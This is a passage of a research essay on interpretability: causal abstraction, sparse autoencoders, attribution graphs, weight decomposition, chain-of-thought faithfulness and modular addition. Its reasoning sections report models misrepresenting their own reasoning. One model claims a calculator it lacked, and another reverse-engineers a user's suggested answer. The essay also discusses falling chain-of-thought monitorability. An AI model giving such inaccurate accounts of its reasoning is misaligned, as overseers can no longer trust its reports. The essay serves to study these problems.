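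They then removed those two coordinates from the model's activations. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing two coordinates at random. Addition evidently depends little on them, although they acknowledge that other components might have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. They could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten. This would be strange if they had found a real carry, which can only add ten to the total.

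A researcher who looked only at the intervention's accuracy would have concluded that Llama carries a 1 in that layer. She might then have grouped its runs by whether the sum needs a carry and calculated a success rate for each group. The rates would be correct, but she would be wrong to think that the groups reflected a step the model takes there. Showing that only one alignment map passes the test would not help either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that a unique alignment can still be parasitic.

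### Covering more of the network's states

All these tests insert only values that some input produces. A stricter definition of causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree under every possible intervention on the algorithm's variables. Under that definition, the proof that any algorithm fits any network would fail. The proof relies on having more activations to choose from than mixtures to place, and the map would lose that freedom if it had to give the right result for every possible value of every coordinate.

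However, the demand is too strong to use as it stands. Nobody can test infinitely many activations, and a network may behave oddly on activations far from any it normally computes. An algorithm could accurately describe how the network handles real inputs and still fail on these unusual activations.

Researchers can test some of the states in between. Sutter, Yao and colleagues took their map's two coordinates for the carry and moved activations to points across the plane these coordinates define. Sums with and without a carry lay towards opposite ends of one diagonal, but the model's answer changed by ten only when the researchers moved an activation along the other, perpendicular diagonal. The difference in position between sums with and without a carry therefore did not affect the answer.

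They did the same in Pythia-1B for a variable they had good reason to think the model does use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The ordinary activations for singular subjects already lay in the region where the model prefers singular verbs, and those for plural subjects lay in the plural region. The difference between the inputs and the difference in the output ran in the same direction. The test isn't decisive, since a model might process two variables separately even if their directions aren't at right angles. But it can reveal a parasite that high intervention accuracy would hide.

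## Do learned features give a natural set of units?

Researchers have to think of the carry before they can test whether Llama carries a 1 when adding. They would prefer to start from a list of everything a network represents, found without deciding in advance what to look for. If only one such list existed, everyone could describe the model's answers using the same parts.

A network's neurons are the obvious candidates for units, but many of them respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Some do have simple roles, like the 28 neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B add. A likely reason for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. For example, a network can represent three features with two neurons by giving the features directions 120 degrees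 apart. Each neuron's activation then depends on at least two of the features.

### Rewriting activations as a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations to find these directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features:

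$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant and each direction has length 1. In the standard version, training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. A popular variant, TopK, has no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

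Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, which is the full set of features, and the loss does not determine which size is right. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 small.

The penalty can also favour features that the network doesn't use as units. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs two active features for a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and both have strength 1, the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, because the combined feature's strength is the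 length of their sum. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, but the larger one has the lower loss, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

### Missing features and composite features

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units have no smaller parts). They tested completeness by stitching, or adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If a new feature improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

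Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary. One of these 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 22 per cent higher on inputs that activated this feature than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 13 per cent higher. The smaller dictionary had evidently missed something, not just described it more coarsely.

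Other features in larger dictionaries are narrower versions of features found in smaller ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In one earlier study, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

To test whether features are atomic, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary's 49,152 feature directions. This meta-autoencoder described each direction using about four of 2,304 simpler ones. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

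The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that features have parts. The meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the feature directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein may be missing from the list of parts. A direction can also be a sum of other directions even if the network never uses them separately. To show that the model treats Einstein as a famous German scientist, someone would have to change one of these parts and check that the model's answers change to match.

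### Different seeds, different features

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its direction was within about 45 degrees of its partner's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

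Only 30 per cent of the features were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent in a dictionary of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M. Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

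The overlap fell as dictionaries got larger and as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even when both had about the same number of active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

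### Can dictionaries be made consistent?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think this is too pessimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries in Pythia-160M. That figure isn't comparable with the 42 per cent, because it is the average similarity between paired features, whereas the 42 per cent is the share of pairs above a cut-off. If 60 per cent of pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80 but only 60 per cent would count as shared. Consistency also varied with how often a feature was active, from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

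Song and colleagues found TopK dictionaries more consistent than those trained with a penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. The two groups used different layers, dictionary sizes and measures, and Song's group tuned each kind of dictionary for consistency before comparing them. A later study agrees with Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared with other seeds. Here are their results for dictionaries with about 60 features active at once:

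| Kind of dictionary | Variation in activations reproduced | Features that reappeared at least 95% of the time | Features that reappeared at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained for several levels of sparsity) | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The most consistent dictionaries here reproduced the activations least well. But Gerasimov and colleagues also built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often across several dictionaries, then trained it briefly. This new dictionary was more consistent than an ordinary TopK dictionary and reproduced the activations nearly as well.

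Some of the disagreement between seeds may be harmless. If several of a network's features lie in one plane, each dictionary may use different axes for that plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features, those that rarely reappeared across seeds, tended to lie in a smaller part of the activation space, and that this part was much the same for every seed. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. They don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a different choice of axes. Where one does, researchers could agree on the plane but not on which features in it to name.

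Song and colleagues also appeal to a theorem about when a dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation combines at most $k$ features, and no two such combinations give the same activation. Then any two dictionaries of the same size that meet this condition and perfectly rebuild a suitable set of activations must contain the same features, apart from their order and scale. For a dictionary of $n$ features, the theorem guarantees a suitable set of this size:

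$$k \binom{n}{k}^2$$

With 16,384 features and 32 active at once, the formula gives more than $10^{200}$ activations. Fewer may be enough in practice. For artificial data with 16 features and 3 active at once, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK dictionaries recovered the true features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples.

A bigger difficulty is that those dictionaries had exactly as many features as the data. When Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with room for 160 features on data that had only 80, the dictionaries still matched the true features with a score of 0.95. They matched each other at only 0.77, because they could learn different near-duplicates of the same feature. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, or whether there is a definite number. The theorem also covers only pairs of dictionaries of the same size, so even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't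 show which size to use.

Nested dictionaries make the choice of dictionary size less important. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), one large dictionary contains several dictionaries of increasing size. For example, the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and the first 16,000 features might each have to reconstruct the activation on their own. This pushes general features towards the front and lets later ones be more specific. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features in every training run.

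Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, as one would choose the resolution of an image. The comparison with resolution works for colours and shapes, because features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles together cover everything blue. It works less well for "make sure", which the smallest dictionary missed, and it doesn't work when two dictionaries of the same size contain different features.

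### How features enter an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for 36+59 used features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. In the cross-layer version they used, one feature can contribute to the outputs of several later blocks.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoder features for the MLP blocks. Its outputs don't exactly match the original model's, so they correct them for the run they want to explain. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the block's real output and the transcoder's prediction. If the real output along some direction is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8, the error term is 2. They also hold the attention weights at their values from that run. The replacement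 model then gives the same output as the original for that run, and the graph's arrows show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

The error terms make the totals correct, but no arrows lead into them, so if much of the answer depends on one, the graph doesn't show where that part came from. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended to a particular token, because the attention weights are held fixed. Both the error terms and the attention weights come from a single run, so even a small change to the prompt requires a new graph.

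A replacement model can also reach the right output in a different way from the original. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders for a small four-layer language model whose prediction error was 2.71. When the best of these replaced all four MLP blocks, and each received activations containing the mistakes of earlier transcoders, the prediction error rose by only 0.32. But when such transcoders received the original model's correct activations, the error rose by 1.6 to 2.2, because they had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which isn't part of the original computation. These transcoders were trained to match the model's final output. Transcoders are more often trained to match each block's output, which may give them less scope to compensate.

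The graph depends on the choice of dictionary. Suppose a model correctly names Germany as the country where Einstein was born. With one dictionary, the graph might show an Einstein feature leading to "Germany". With another, it might show separate features for scientists and for German things, with only the German feature leading to "Germany". Both graphs could have small error terms, but the first groups this run with other runs about Einstein, while the second groups it with runs about anything German. The model's success rates for these two groups could be very different.

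Even with a perfect dictionary, Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an attribution graph would record how strongly one part influenced another but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Decomposing the weights

Some researchers decompose a model's weights instead of its activations, because activations are the results of a computation and the weights help to produce them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that an early method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. The paper's own method could handle slightly larger models and was better at finding known mechanisms in toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor and applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters.

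The successor writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along one direction, $v_c$, and writes a proportional amount along another, $u_c$. A second network predicts which pieces matter at each token. The method then removes the other pieces, wholly or partly, and trains the decomposition to keep the model's output the same. It tries random combinations of removals as well as those that an automated search finds most damaging.

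Removing many different combinations of pieces prevents a decomposition that is only a lookup table from passing the test. Such a decomposition would have a separate piece for every training example, each giving the right output for that example and nothing else. It would pass if the test always removed all the other pieces together, but it fails when some of them stay in place, because they interfere with the output. For the same reason, the method gains little by splitting a general piece into many special ones.

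This seems to help with the problem of size. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, and the method used 6,500 to 7,000 each time. By contrast, the number of features that transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the size of their dictionaries. However, two decompositions could each use 7,000 pieces without using the same ones.

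A piece of the weights can also span several attention heads. In one layer, several heads attended to recent tokens. Removing a single piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix changed it very little. That piece contributed to the attention in all of these heads, which a list of heads would show as several separate processes.

The decomposition is far from exact. With only the pieces marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12 per cent of its training. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also mattered a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the model's output differed from normal by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps it differed by 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every search, because a search can exploit random noise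 in parts the model isn't really using. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

The method also lacks a general measure of how simple a piece is. It uses stand-ins, such as a penalty on pieces that matter for many inputs, and there is no known reason to think these are the best ones. Researchers therefore still have to choose what counts as a simple unit, even if they no longer have to choose the number of units.

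### Does a network have natural joints?

Bushnaq and colleagues describe ideal pieces as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but concede that this assumes real networks have such mechanisms. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. On their view, feature splitting seems like a failure only if you expect a single set of true features.

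Like neuroscientists, who look for mechanisms at several levels, they don't treat any one level as more mechanistic than the rest. They therefore expect researchers to need different units for controlling a model's outputs than for understanding how it generalises or detecting deception.

This is a good reply to the problem of dictionary size. Someone studying what a model knows about Einstein may want a single feature for him, while someone studying how it connects people with countries may want separate features for the parts. The reply is less helpful when dictionaries differ only in their random seed, because they don't describe different levels of mechanism and the researcher's purpose gives no reason to prefer either. Williams and colleagues could reply that the choice doesn't matter if both dictionaries support the same predictions and interventions, but a researcher with only one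 dictionary can't check whether they do. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single dictionary are useful for exploration, but they want researchers to measure consistency before using those features to verify that a model is safe.

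## Can the model's written reasoning serve as the description?

Circuits and attribution graphs describe a single forward pass, but many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied how one such model, DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, answers difficult mathematics questions. The model's responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each token takes a forward pass, so even a perfect circuit for one pass would explain very little of a response.

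The written reasoning, called a chain of thought, is a natural candidate for a description of the whole run because it is in ordinary language and already divided into steps. It is also part of the computation. If the model writes 15 in one sentence, later passes can use the 15 without working it out again. Bogdan and colleagues treat the sentence as an intermediate unit, more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps.

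However, an answer can depend on a text that misdescribes how the model reached it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra forward passes that writing provides, although the words don't reflect what those passes compute. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. In the last two cases, the answer depends on the text even though the text describes the computation poorly.

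No single test catches all three problems. Here are the main tests:

| Test | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a suggested answer to the prompt and checks whether the reasoning mentions it | An influence that the text leaves out |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | Whether the model needs the rest |
| Inserted mistake | Makes one of the steps wrong | Whether later steps follow the text |
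| Paraphrase | Rewords the steps but keeps their meaning | Whether the exact wording matters |
| Resampling | Has the model write a different sentence and continue, many times | How much the sentence changes the chance of each answer |

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In a hint test, the researcher asks a model the same question with and without a suggested answer. If the suggestion changes the model's answer, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), the chains of thought mentioned using the hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of the cases where it had affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also gives a rate below 20 per cent.

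A researcher can't tell from one run whether the hint made the difference. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer in 30 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 50 of those 80 answers, or 62.5 per cent, and the model might have given the other 30 anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) allows for this with the score

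$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of these answers that a monitor attributes to the hint}}{\text{smallest share that the hint must have caused}},\ 1\right)$$

where a monitor is a person or program that reads the reasoning. If the monitor attributes 40 of the 80 answers to the hint, the score is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. This avoids penalising a model for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. But the score compares shares rather than individual runs, so some of the 40 could be runs in which the model would have given that answer anyway.

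Newer figures vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites an evaluation by Young (2026) of 12 open-weight models, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on a model's training method than on its size. These rates are far higher than Chen and colleagues', but the models differ and the scoring may too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier evidence that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. A rate measured on one set of questions may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

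*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports the same problem with ordinary questions that contain no planted hint. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then say yes again when asked the reverse, giving different reasoning each time. This suggests that something other than the stated reasons, perhaps a tendency to say yes, decided both answers. Models that reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

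### Sentences that change the answer

Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models need their chains of thought. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), models could still reach the right answer when the researchers stopped the reasoning early or introduced errors. If an answer stays the same after every such change, the model probably didn't use the written reasoning to reach it.

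*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* points out that cutting written reasoning shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what the model writes next. A model that can work out 36+59 without writing anything might still follow a written "6+9=14" to the answer 94.

Bogdan and colleagues first tried a form of early answering. After each sentence, they made the model answer immediately, 100 times, and measured how much the sentence had shifted its answers. Sentences that carried out calculations had the largest effect. But suppose an early sentence plans a calculation that takes the model another thirty sentences. If the model has to answer right after the plan, the plan seems to have no effect, and the whole effect is attributed to the calculation, even though the plan made the calculation almost inevitable.

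Resampling avoids this by letting the model finish. The researchers generated 100 continuations that kept a sentence $S$, and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote another sentence $T$ in its place. From the second group they used only those in which $T$ differed enough in meaning from $S$. The sentence's importance is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

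where $A$ is the final answer with $S$ and $A'$ the final answer without it. The measure $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they diverge. If the model answers 19 in 80 per cent of continuations with the sentence and 40 per cent without it, and answers 20 in all the others, the importance is 0.38.

By this measure, sentences in which the model planned or expressed doubt mattered more than those in which it calculated or recalled facts. One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five base-16 digits at four binary digits each would give 20, but the first 6 is written 110 rather than 0110, so the answer is 19. The model first worked toward 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, and the chance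 rose sharply. Early answering did not show that this sentence was important.

Resampling also measures the reliability of an unusually specific type of process. The model can answer this question many times after the same twelve sentences, and the share of continuations that end in 19 estimates the success rate of that process.

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with a third method, in which they stopped the model from attending to one sentence and measured the effect on each later one. The two methods' results correlated positively in 19 of 20 responses, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. Even so, with a correlation this low, the methods will often disagree about which of two sentences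 mattered more. The study also used only ten questions, all of which the model gets right 25 to 75 per cent of the time, and a single sentence has more scope to change the answer to such questions than to easy ones.

### Did the model carry the 1?

A sentence in a model's written reasoning can be important to the answer and still be wrong about where its contents came from. Lindsey and colleagues compared chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. In a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph did show the model taking the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied.

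In a third case, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the result was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different result, the model changed its reasoning to reach it, whereas suggestions never changed its answer for the square root of 64. A test that altered the written 0.8 might well show that the next step depended on it, even though the model did not get 0.8 by computing a cosine.

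Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the answer to 36+59 first and for an explanation afterwards, so its claim to have carried a 1 can't have helped to produce the answer. Their attribution graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same rough-total and last-digit paths as for the sum on its own, but no carry.

The model's report that it used longhand addition is probably false as an account of that forward pass. "It added the two numbers" would be a coarser description of the two paths, but longhand addition is a different method. The report could still be true, because the graph is incomplete and could have missed a carry computed alongside the other paths. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

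The report is still a sound justification of the answer, since carrying the 1 does give 95. It could also be true of a different run. If Haiku had written out the longhand method before answering, later passes could have used the 1 from the text. "It carried the 1" could then be true of the run as a whole, even if, at a finer level of detail, the pass that added 6 and 9 used a lookup table. In the actual conversation, nothing carried a 1 from one pass to the next before the model answered.

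Lindsey and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. The model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to add through a different process. It could therefore become good at both without its explanations describing how it adds.

Testing the model on more sums might not expose the mismatch. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful if it correctly implies what the model will do when researchers change the factors presented as decisive. This test works well for a claim such as "I rejected the application because of the applicant's income", because researchers can change the income. But longhand and the two paths, if both work properly, give the same total for every sum, so a model that always adds correctly would pass whichever method it used. According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning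 in LLMs*, Parcalabescu and Frank made a more general form of this objection in 2024, arguing that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent rather than how it works inside.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore identify concepts inside the model that are active both when it reasons in writing and when it answers directly. They then remove these shared concepts and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. They conclude that finding the same concepts in both cases isn't enough to show that the written reasoning is faithful, because the concepts may not drive the answer.

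### What a model can report

If models learn to explain and to compute separately, their reports might never draw on the computation at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that some do. They looked for the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that the model is in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

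$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \quad \text{with } t' \geq t$$

This gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

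The directions strongly affect what the model reports. When it had thought of soccer, swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it name rugby instead. The model also reasons with the directions, which is more surprising because the researchers chose them for their effect on words. When it had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time. A report that the model had thought of a spider would therefore match a step it had used to reach its answer.

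Other computations bypass these directions. In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of similar length and continued it, breaking its own lines at about the right place. No directions for numbers were active as it did so, and swapping the directions for line lengths in the forties with those for lengths in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, directions for numbers became active and the model answered 46. The same swap now changed the answer to 65. The model had information about line length in both cases, but its correct answer doesn't show that it uses a number it can report to break lines.

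It is unclear whether a model can accurately report its intermediate results when it adds. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4+17)×2+7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order in successive layers, so a report of these numbers would have been right. However, swapping the directions for number words worked poorly in other prompts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or that these directions may not match the way it represents them. Even a correct list of intermediate results wouldn't show how the model obtained them. A report of 21 would be correct whether the model reached it by carrying, by rotation or from a lookup table.

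Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that writing steps down changes how the model works. They suppressed the most active directions while the model solved school mathematics problems. This did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They think the text held results that the model would otherwise have had to hold internally. Reasoning written before an answer is therefore more likely to describe the process accurately than an explanation requested afterwards, at least for the results it records.

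### How far developers rely on written reasoning

Developers mainly read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. For this, the text only has to reveal what the monitor is looking for, not fully describe the computation. However, *Lie to Me* describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, but warns that this advantage may not survive changes in training or continued scaling. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues called such monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy.

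Later disclosures are less encouraging. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models. Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning than earlier models could. A model that does more within each pass needs to write down fewer intermediate results, so its chain of thought may describe the run more coarsely even if every sentence in it is true.

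Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, although Davies and Bearman note that its internal measures of unfaithful reasoning are improving. Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors but says the model's reasoning is still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports a set of tests covering all the main ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The companies also rely mostly on private evaluations, which outsiders can't easily repeat, so Davies and Bearman want them to give qualified third parties access to the unedited reasoning.

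## When do two descriptions pick out the same computation?

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation describes carrying a 1, while the attribution graph shows two paths. These are different methods, although both give 95. Other pairs of descriptions are harder to judge. The rotation and two-path accounts may describe the same process at different levels of detail, and two circuits can share few edges yet work equally well. To decide such cases, we need a criterion for when two descriptions pick out the same computation. Researchers use at least four criteria, often without saying which, and each fails in some cases.

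By the loosest criterion, two descriptions pick out the same computation if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 then counts as the same computation as longhand addition on those numbers. But the two fail differently when damaged. Changing one entry in the table makes one sum wrong, while dropping the carry from the ones column in longhand addition makes 4,500 sums wrong.

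People usually compare circuits by counting shared parts. This can make different computations look the same, because one name-mover head in GPT-2 small works for both orders of the names but responds to different signals in each. It can also make equivalent computations look different, as with the interchangeable copying circuits in Pythia.

A third criterion is that two parts perform the same computation if one can replace the other. This only applies the input-output test to a part instead of the whole, since a calculator would work just as well if the table replaced its longhand chip. The criterion also counts two chips as different when they use the same longhand method but code the digits with different voltages, because neither can replace the other.

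Under the last criterion, two descriptions pick out the same computation if they simplify to a common coarser description or can be expanded into a common finer one. The first test needs a limit on how coarse the common description may be, because every method of adding simplifies to "it adds". The second is also easy to pass, because any two true descriptions of one run can be expanded into the same matrix arithmetic. That shows they are compatible, but not that they mean the same thing.

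### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-studied test case is modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero at a fixed limit called the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 59 and found two algorithms.

The Clock is the rotation method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in GPT-J. With a modulus of 12, each step round the circle is 30 degrees, so 8+6 becomes 240+180 = 420 degrees, the same angle as 60 degrees, which represents 2. The Pizza starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For any two numbers that total 2 modulo 12, this midpoint falls on the same line through the centre. Each total has its own line, so the network can get the total from the line the midpoint is on.

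The Pizza fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals are different. This weakness appears in the scores that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle of one step. The extra factor in the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. These are the scores for the right answer to four sums that all total 2:

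| Sum (modulus 12) | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7+7 | 1 | 1 |
| 8+6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9+5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10+4 | 1 | 0 |

With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get low scores. The networks compensate by using several circles with different step sizes, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

The Clock must multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which a transformer can do with its attention weights. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which neurons can compute easily. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a standard transformer with one whose attention weights were fixed and equal. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4 per cent of sums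 right, while the standard network got them all right.

They also introduced a measure called distance irrelevance, which is close to 0 if the score for the right answer depends mainly on the difference between the two numbers, and close to 1 if the difference hardly matters. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the standard one 0.85, as expected if the first used the Pizza and the second used the Clock.

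How well a formula fits the scores is a poorer guide. For single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75 per cent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap. When one algorithm generated artificial scores, the other algorithm's formulas accounted for 81 per cent of the variation, so a researcher who tried only the wrong algorithm might have accepted it.

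### One algorithm after all?

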